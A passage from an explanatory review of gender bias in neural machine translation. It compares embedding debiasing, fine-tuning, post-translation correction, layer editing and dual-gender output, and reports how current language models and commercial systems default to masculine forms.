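| Ukrainian | 72 of 128 feminine | 128 of 128 feminine | masculine | feminine |
| Russian | none feminine | none feminine | masculine | masculine |

In Spanish, debiasing made the correct feminine form more common, but most translations still used the masculine form. In three languages, it didn't change the gender used to translate "they". In Ukrainian, the translation went from always using one gender to always using the other, though the English sentence states neither. Across all the Ukrainian sentences, masculine forms became 8.41 percent less common, compared with 0.88 to 2.49 percent in the other languages. The researchers suspect that the Ukrainian model is less stable because it had less training data.

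The example also shows that neither a rise nor a fall in entropy is good in itself. For the Spanish sentence with "she", entropy rose from 1.64 to 1.85 as the translations improved, because the feminine forms were still a minority. The Ukrainian translations also improved, but their entropy fell from 2.75 to 2.05 as all of them came to use the feminine.

### Are untreated tables or split words to blame?

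Debiasing one embedding table leaves the others unchanged. Even if "mechanic" is neutral in the encoder, the decoder may still favour the masculine translation. The 2024 researchers tested all eight combinations of treated and untreated tables, and their conclusions didn't change. If untreated tables were the main obstacle, treating all three should have made a clear difference. The choice of table affects the result, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason the gains are small.

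*Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues, 2023) tests the effect of splitting words, using masculine and feminine translations of 40 job titles in German, Spanish and Hebrew. OPUS-MT's tokeniser usually split the feminine forms into more pieces. The larger the difference in the number of pieces, the more the model tended to favour the form with fewer. The correlations were between −0.37 and −0.41 for stereotypical and anti-stereotypical forms.

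But common words are usually not split into pieces, so the real cause might be how often each form appeared in the training data. The researchers counted the forms in about a million sentence pairs per language from OPUS-MT's training collection. In the German sample, masculine forms were almost ten times as common as feminine ones. After accounting for frequency, the researchers found no significant relationship between the number of pieces and accuracy. They had only 45 to 67 word pairs per language, so a small effect could still exist.

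Word frequency may also help explain why debiasing worked best on single-token job titles in German. Those titles are the most common ones, so they appeared most often in the model's training. A fair test would compare single-token and multi-token titles of equal frequency, which the 2024 study didn't do.

### How context and later layers restore gender

The encoder can recreate a stereotype even after debiasing has removed it from the table. Suppose the first coordinate represents gender, with positive values for female, and debiasing has set it to zero:

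mechanic = (0, 0.8, 0.2), nurse = (0, 0.2, 0.8)

The next layer calculates a new gender coordinate as a weighted sum of all three numbers. If training has given it the weights (1, −0.5, 0.5), the results are

mechanic: 0 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3
nurse: 0 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3

A layer above the embeddings can again associate "mechanic" with men and "nurse" with women, because their vectors still differ in other coordinates. The model needs those differences to translate the two words differently. A finished model learned its weights while the vectors were still biased, so its layers may well contain such associations. This is an inference from how the layers work. Neither study of OPUS-MT measured whether gender returned in the layers above the edited table, and the 2024 researchers left debiasing those layers to future work.

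There is better evidence that embedding edits don't address how the model uses the pronoun. In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, Manna's team found that English–Italian OPUS-MT attends to gender cues mainly through a single attention head in an early layer. Two larger models, mBART and NLLB-200, spread this attention over more heads and translated gender more accurately, though a comparison of only three models doesn't show that the spread caused the better results. But if one head carries most of the information from "she" to "mechanic", neutralizing the embedding of "mechanic" only weakens the stereotype the pronoun has to override and doesn't make that head more reliable.

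A model with a strong masculine default can still use pronouns well. In a November 2026 study of translation-tuned language models, Manna and colleagues found that TowerPlus had the strongest default of the models they tested. When the source pronoun was "they", 89 to 93 percent of its translations that showed a gender were masculine. Yet it also used pronouns best, translating both the "he" and the "she" version correctly in 64 to 87 percent of sentence pairs, depending on the language. Switching off the attention heads that attend to the pronoun generally changed more anti-stereotypical translations than stereotypical ones, so the model relies on those heads more when the correct translation goes against a stereotype.

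Making better use of the pronoun inside a model may not improve the translation either. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna's team found that further training on translation data helped Llama 2 incorporate gender cues into its vectors for the translated job titles, but this didn't directly improve the output. None of these experiments combined changes to the attention heads with embedding debiasing, so it is still unknown whether hard debiasing would achieve more in a model that uses pronouns well.

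### When the target language has no neutral choice

The grammar of the target language limits what neutral English vectors can achieve. Even a model with no gender preference usually has to write a masculine or feminine noun. When the English leaves the gender open, removing a stereotype can only change how often the model chooses each form, as in the Ukrainian mechanic example.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues explain that the Russian word "врач" (doctor) is grammatically masculine, but Russian speakers also use it for women because the feminine "врачиха" can sound rude. The verb can then show the doctor's gender. OPUS-MT sometimes translated "the courier thanked" this way, with a masculine noun and a feminine verb. A test that checks only the noun counts such a translation as wrong.

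This may explain part of Russian's small gains, since debiasing cannot lead a model to a feminine noun that people avoid. The researchers found less variety in the Russian translations of sentences with such job titles. But neither study compared the effect of debiasing on these titles with its effect on others, so the connection to the small gains is an inference.

### Retraining the tables instead of projecting them

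Changing the embedding tables can have a larger effect if the changes are based on the model's own mistakes. Eluz and colleagues froze the rest of OPUS-MT and retrained only its embedding layer on simple sentences such as "She is the doctor", with equal numbers of men and women. The retraining took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. Accuracy improved and the preference for masculine forms decreased, while translation quality stayed about the same.

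They then repeated the retraining after adding every job title to the vocabulary as a single token. These are the results for the untreated models and for this second version:

| | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender accuracy | 62.2% → 67.8% | 56.3% → 58.0% | 52.1% → 52.4% |
| Gap between men and women (ΔG) | 9.6 → 1.1 | 16.4 → 14.0 | 12.3 → 10.4 |
| Gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical (ΔS) | 12.5 → 21.7 | 16.7 → 18.2 | 40.4 → 40.7 |
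| BLEU | 31.4 → 29.1 | 42.8 → 38.3 | 36.0 → 35.1 |

Keeping the job titles whole added little to the German results and lowered translation quality in all three languages, which is further evidence that splitting them isn't the main problem. The German results also show that the embedding tables can affect the output substantially, since accuracy rose by 5.6 points and the advantage for men almost disappeared.

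In German, however, the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences grew by more than nine points. Retraining without the new tokens also widened it in German and Spanish. Training on the new sentences made the model write more feminine forms, but it apparently used many of them for women in jobs it already associated with women. In "She is the doctor", the pronoun can refer to only one person, so the sentence doesn't teach the model to work out which of two people "she" describes.

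## What reduces gender bias in translation more effectively?

Changing only OPUS-MT's embedding tables usually raised gender accuracy by less than six points. In 2020, fine-tuning entire translation models on 388 short sentences for a few minutes had already raised gender accuracy by 14 to 19 points. Newer methods have the model identify a person's gender before it translates, correct the finished translation, or give the user both forms. Most of them reduce bias more than embedding debiasing does, but several also make the translation worse or create a new imbalance.

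### Fine-tuning on 388 sentences

Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, treated debiasing as adapting a trained model to a small new domain. For each of 194 job titles, they wrote two sentences, such as "The engineer finished his work" and "The engineer finished her work". They translated these into German, Spanish and Hebrew, checked the translations by hand, and continued training ordinary Transformer models on them.

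They stopped when translation quality on a validation set had fallen by 5 percent. In a second version, they went on until the model had learned the sentences almost completely. Each cell in this table gives gender accuracy on WinoMT, then BLEU on ordinary text:

| | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60.1%, 42.7 | 49.6%, 27.8 | 51.3%, 23.8 |
| Stopped early | 78.3%, 40.8 | 68.6%, 26.7 | 65.7%, 22.9 |
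| Trained to the end | 85.3%, 36.5 | 72.4%, 25.3 | 72.6%, 22.5 |
| Stopped early, no job titles from WinoMT | 71.2%, 40.6 | 64.1%, 26.5 | 56.5%, 23.1 |

The last row is a check on whether the models had merely learned words such as "Ärztin". For this version, Saunders and Byrne removed every job title that occurs in WinoMT and replaced them with sentences like "The tall woman finished her work". About three quarters of the gain remained in Spanish and about 60 percent in German, but little more than a third in Hebrew. Vocabulary therefore explains part of the improvement in Spanish and German, and most of it in Hebrew.

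The early-stopped models also translated references to men and women more equally. In German, the gap between men and women (ΔG) went from 18.6 to −0.7, and the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences (ΔS) fell from 13.4 to 6.5. In Spanish, the original model's ΔS was just 2.0 because it produced more than six masculine forms for every feminine one, and so did about equally badly on both kinds of sentence. The change to −8.7 with early stopping is therefore not clear evidence that the model got worse.

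WinoMT is balanced, so neither guessing nor following stereotypes would get much more than half of it right. The German model must have been using the pronoun, though it may have been using it crudely. Each training sentence mentions only one person, so a model could learn to make everyone feminine whenever "her" appears. WinoMT checks only the person the pronoun refers to, so such translations would still be scored as correct.

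Saunders and Byrne also tried the more obvious remedy of balancing real text. They swapped the gendered words in the English half of the training data, had the original model translate the result, and trained on the swapped sentences alone or together with the originals. This larger set took hours of training instead of minutes and worked less well than the small set of correct sentences. Accuracy rose by only about three to four points in German and Spanish and fell by about three in Hebrew. The original model's translations were biased, so the model relearned some of its old errors from the balanced text.

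### Limiting what the model forgets

A network that trains only on sentences like "The engineer finished her work" starts to lose its ability to translate anything else, which lowers its BLEU score. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Saunders and Byrne tried two remedies.

The first, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the error L that training minimises:

L + λ × (sum over all weights j of Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼ⁰)²)

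Here θⱼ⁰ is a weight's value in the original model and θⱼ is its new value. Fⱼ estimates how much the original model's translations depend on that weight. The penalty is small for changing unimportant weights and large for changing important ones, and λ sets its overall strength.

The second remedy keeps both models. The original model translates the sentence, and a program lists every version of that translation that differs only in gender. For "der Arzt", the list includes "die Ärztin" and ungrammatical mixtures such as "die Arzt". The fine-tuned model then picks the version to which it assigns the highest probability. It can't damage the rest of the sentence because the versions differ only in gender.

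| | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on important weights | 74.2%, 42.2 | 67.8%, 27.2 | 65.2%, 23.3 |
| Original model, corrected by the early-stopped one | 74.5%, 42.7 | 64.2%, 27.8 | 58.4%, 23.9 |
| Original model, corrected by the fully trained one | 81.7%, 42.5 | 68.4%, 27.7 | 63.8%, 23.6 |

The results in the last row are the most impressive, with accuracy rising by 12 to 22 points and BLEU falling by at most 0.2. Hebrew benefited least, probably because its original model had only 185,000 training sentences. The second model has nothing to correct if the first translation doesn't contain the right job title in any form.

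This method also works on commercial systems whose internals are not public. Saunders and Byrne applied it to translations that Stanovsky and colleagues had collected from four commercial services in 2019, and accuracy rose for every service in all three languages. SYSTRAN's accuracy in German rose from 48.6 to 78.4 percent. Microsoft's rose less, from 74.1 to 82.0 percent, but its ΔS fell from 30.2 to 4.0. The method requires a second model and a list of gendered word forms for each language.

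These systems are old, so their exact scores are a poor guide to how current ones perform. The comparison with embedding debiasing is still useful because both methods started from similar Transformer models. Hard debiasing also leaves translation quality almost unchanged, but its best gain in German was 4.2 points, measured only on the anti-stereotypical sentences.

### Finding the person's gender first

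Fine-tuning can directly teach a model that a pronoun indicates a person's gender, rather than leaving it to infer this from phrases such as "her work". In *Linguistic Knowledge-Infused Fine-Tuning for Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (May 2026), Garcia Estrada, Mash and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter language models to identify the gendered people in a sentence, and the words that reveal their gender, before translating it. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

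In translation from English to Spanish, gender accuracy rose by 15 percentage points and the gap between genders shrank by 27. The test was MT-GenEval, which uses sentences from Wikipedia instead of templates. If the gap is the difference in accuracy between equally large groups of men and women, accuracy rose by about 28 points for women and only one or two for men. Results for Catalan were similar. Mistral, a general-purpose model, gained more than SalamandraTA, which its developers had already trained for translation.

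A simpler way to supply the gender is to write it before the sentence, as in "<female> My mother is a doctor." Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica (2026), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models*, compared this with correcting the finished translation. To test tagging, they fine-tuned OPUS-MT and mBART on 1,287 tagged sentences about people's jobs. To test correction, they gave the untreated translation to Lapa, a Ukrainian language model, and prompted it to put the job title into the stated gender without changing the sentence structure.

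Their headline accuracies are hard to interpret. They run from 76 to 87 percent, but six of the ten test templates leave the gender open, and the researchers counted masculine translations of these as correct. Two more templates are about a man called Tom. A system that always used the masculine would therefore score 80 percent, more than untreated OPUS-MT. The sentences about Anne and Tom are more revealing:

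| | Anne feminine | Tom masculine | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 25% | 91% | 42.3 |
| OPUS-MT, tagged | 12% | 94% | 28.5 |
| OPUS-MT, corrected | 69% | 94% | 47.2 |
| mBART | 50% | 94% | 48.7 |
| mBART, tagged | 4% | 98% | 22.2 |
| mBART, corrected | 77% | 97% | 63.9 |

(The Anne and Tom figures are averages of two templates each.)

Tagging made the problem worse. Afterwards, mBART didn't produce a single feminine translation of "Anne is an experienced …" for any of the 81 occupations. Ivanovs and colleagues suspect that 1,287 sentences were too few to overcome what the models had already learned. Earlier studies with more training data found that tags help, so this result is evidence against tagging with little data more than against tagging in general. BLEU also fell sharply, though COMET, the other quality score, hardly changed.

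Correction greatly reduced gender bias, and translation quality also improved. OPUS-MT's accuracy for women in jobs that people associate with men rose from 10 to 53 percent. With hard debiasing, the same family of models stayed at about 34 percent on anti-stereotypical Ukrainian sentences, although that test was harder. In some corrected sentences, the adjective became feminine but the job title stayed masculine.

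But the experiment's instructions specified which gender to use, so Lapa never had to infer it from the sentence. Inferring it is trivial in "Anne is a doctor", but in a WinoMT sentence with two people, the main difficulty is working out whom the pronoun refers to. A corrector given the wrong gender would presumably introduce errors as readily as it removes them.

### Editing the deeper layers

Embedding debiasing fails partly because later layers can restore the stereotype. Limisiewicz and colleagues therefore edited those layers in their 2025 method, 2DAMA. Their translation experiments used ALMA-R, a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters that its developers tuned for translation. The method changes feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that transform each token's vector after attention has mixed in information from the others. It works roughly like this:

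1. Give the model unfinished translations of sentences such as "The mechanic is there", where the next German word has to be "der" or "die". Record the vectors that enter each chosen layer.
2. Calculate which outputs from that layer would make the masculine or feminine word most probable.
3. Use LEACE to find the directions in which the layer's output varies with the stereotype.
4. Do the same with words whose gender is a fact, such as "king" and "queen".
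5. Erase the stereotype directions by changing the layer's weights, but spare any direction that carries much more factual gender than stereotype.

The fifth step is possible only because factual gender is concentrated in a few directions, while the stereotype is spread weakly over hundreds. In one layer of Llama 2, for instance, the method found 724 directions related to the stereotype, kept 12 and erased the rest. Those 12 contained 0.4 percent of the stereotype's covariance but about 31 percent of factual gender's.

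The rest of factual gender's covariance was lost, and the model's behaviour in English shows a similar compromise. Limisiewicz and colleagues measured how strongly stereotypical and factual gender each affected the choice between "he" and "she". Erasing every stereotype direction left 40 percent of the stereotype's original influence and 49 percent of factual gender's. Sparing some of those directions preserved more of factual gender's influence, 64 percent, but also more of the stereotype's, 49 percent.

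In translation, the outcome depended on the language. These are the WinoMT gaps for ALMA-R, where the threshold t controls how many directions the method spares:

| | German, stereotype gap (ΔS) | German, men–women gap (ΔG) | Czech, stereotype gap (ΔS) | Czech, men–women gap (ΔG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 30.5 | 3.7 | 26.3 | 2.1 |
| Every stereotype direction erased | 20.5 | 10.0 | 21.6 | 17.7 |
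| 2DAMA, few directions spared (t = 0.05) | 22.6 | 3.3 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| 2DAMA, more directions spared (t = 1) | 22.1 | −10.1 | 22.4 | 7.2 |

In German, the stricter setting reduced the stereotype gap by about a quarter without making translation less equal for men and women. In Czech, it reduced the gap by almost a third, but the model became much better at translating sentences about men than about women, probably because erasure also weakened the pronoun's gender signal and the model used masculine forms by default. Sparing more directions from erasure halved the damage in Czech but left German with a ten-point gap in favour of women, so no single setting suited both languages.

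The size of the German improvement is also uncertain, because a second comparison in the same paper gives a stereotype gap of 14.4 for what appears to be the same model and setting. And a gap can shrink because the model gets worse at the easier sentences, which a table of gaps alone wouldn't show.

The quality of translations from English fell slightly, from 86.7 to 85.1 on COMET for German and from 89.7 to 88.5 for Czech, a larger loss than hard debiasing caused in OPUS-MT. One practical advantage of editing is that it partly carries over between languages. German prompts reduced the stereotype gap in Czech slightly more than Czech prompts did, but they widened the Czech gap between men and women to 21.6.

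### Offering two translations

None of these methods can find the right gender when the source doesn't state one. In such cases, a translation service can offer both forms. Google began doing this in December 2018 for single words translated from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and for sentences translated from Turkish into English. For example, it translated the Turkish "o bir doktor" as both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor".

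Google Research's *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* reports that adding gender labels to a dictionary was enough for single words, but sentences were harder. The first system detected when a Turkish sentence was gender-neutral, produced masculine and feminine translations separately, and checked that they differed only in gender. The two often differed in some unrelated word as well, so users saw only one translation for up to 40 percent of suitable sentences.

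Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, described the replacement, which resembles Saunders and Byrne's correction step:

1. Translate the sentence once, in the usual way.
2. Check whether a neutral source has produced a gendered translation.
3. If so, have a small second model rewrite the translation in the other gender.
4. Show both if gender is the only difference between them.

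Google swapped pronouns in millions of English sentences to train the rewriter. Because "her" can become "him" or "his", it used a language model to pick the more natural version. The rewriter produced the requested gender 99 percent of the time.

Google measured success by how often the system still made a choice that the source didn't justify:

bias reduction = (old rate − new rate) / old rate

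For Turkish, the reduction in bias rose from 60 percent with the first system to 95 percent with the second. It was at least 90 percent for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. When the service showed two translations, it was right to do so 97 percent of the time. These are the company's own figures, and they cover only translation into English, which requires changing little more than the pronouns. In the same month, the company used the older three-step system for English to Spanish, where articles, nouns and adjectives change too.

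No embedding method has come close to a 90 percent reduction, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the service has only stopped presenting one guess as the answer. The underlying translation model is as biased as before. The feature also doesn't help with sentences like "the doctor finished her shift", where only one gender is correct and the model may still get it wrong. According to Google's help page, the feature works only for some words and sentences in some languages, with fewer languages supported for sentences than for single words.

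### Avoiding gender altogether

A translator can also choose words that fit people of any gender. One sentence in mGeNTE mentions "the previous speakers" in a debate. The usual Italian translation is the masculine "gli oratori", but mGeNTE also gives a neutral version, "le persone che mi hanno preceduto negli interventi" (roughly, "the people who spoke before me"). Like this example, half of the sentences in mGeNTE leave the gender open, while the other half specify it.

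*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) used the collection to test whether language models can write such translations on request. The models were good at recognising when a sentence needed neutral wording, but they often translated a sentence with a gendered word after labelling it as neutral. They translated sentences with a stated gender correctly almost every time, while their success with neutral wording was lower and much more variable, and lowest in Greek and Italian. Larger models improved more when the prompt included detailed guidance.

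The difficulty is partly linguistic. The neutral Italian phrase is much longer than "gli oratori", and a whole document written this way could be tiring to read. Ukrainian has even fewer neutral options, since a noun for a single person generally has to be masculine or feminine.

### How well do language models translate gender now?

Large language models have largely replaced the kind of system that most debiasing research used. It would be convenient if they had also solved the problem, since they are much better at using context in general. Manna and colleagues tested this in 2026 by comparing three older models, which have a separate encoder and decoder, with Llama 2 and two versions of it tuned for translation. These are the English–Italian results on WinoMT. The last column requires a correct translation of both the "he" and the "she" version of a sentence:

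| | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, women | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6% | 20.6% | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0% | 41.8% | 30.2% |
| mBART | 60.9% | 46.5% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 | 48.9% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 52.0% | 36.7% |

Size alone didn't help, since mBART did better than Llama 2 with a tenth of the parameters. TowerBase, which is Llama 2 after further training on multilingual text and translations, did no better than Llama 2. Further training TowerBase to follow translation instructions produced TowerInstruct, which more than doubled Llama 2's accuracy for women, although accuracy for men fell from 80.8 to 72.9 percent.

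In November 2026, Manna and colleagues found a much larger effect in newer models. Gemma 2, a general-purpose model, translated both versions correctly in 10 percent of Italian pairs and 20 percent of Spanish ones. TowerPlus, a version of Gemma 2 tuned for translation, did so in 64 and 87 percent. Although nobody designed that tuning to remove gender bias, it improved the use of pronouns far more than any embedding method has. The masculine default remained and was slightly stronger in TowerPlus than in Gemma 2 in all four languages tested.

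A separate comparison from March 2026 had similar results. Staliūnaitė and colleagues measured TowerPlus's gender accuracy on WinoMT at 86.9 percent in Spanish, 75.8 in French, 57.6 in Ukrainian and 51.4 in Russian. TowerPlus scored 19 points above OPUS-MT in Spanish and about 12 in French and Ukrainian, but only 3 in Russian. Hard debiasing changed OPUS-MT's accuracy by less than one point in each language. TowerPlus also produced much better translations overall.

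They found that TowerPlus, unlike OPUS-MT, gave more varied translations in all four languages when the sentence left the gender open than when a pronoun stated it. They take this as a sign of less bias. But Manna's team found that the single translation TowerPlus gives for a sentence with "they" is still usually masculine. The two results are compatible, because the more varied translations need not be evenly split between genders, and most users see only one translation.

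Larger and commercial systems also default to the masculine. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) used 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google Translate, to translate 1,827 sentences from Basque, which has no grammatical gender and no separate words for "he" and "she". Every system favoured masculine job titles in Spanish and French.

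The researchers then compared the translations with employment figures for the Basque Country, where women hold 96.5 percent of housekeeping jobs. Across the systems, roughly 85 percent of the Spanish forms of "housekeeper" were masculine, about 24 times the share the figures would predict. "Nurse" was the only job title that several systems consistently made mostly feminine. In Spanish, GPT-5 followed the employment figures most closely, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.39 for Google Translate and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 still had a strong masculine default. This is possible because the correlation measures only whether a system uses more feminine forms for jobs with more women.

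These were 2025 models, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The November 2026 study includes one newer example, which ChatGPT produced on July 26, 2026. The English sentence was about a cook who made soup for a housekeeper "because he helped clean the room". ChatGPT translated the housekeeper as "la governante", the feminine form, and did the same when the researchers changed "he" to "she". Manna's team had published the same kind of mistake from ChatGPT, also with a housekeeper, in September 2025. Two examples can't show how often the error occurs, but the later one shows that ChatGPT could still make it in July 2026.
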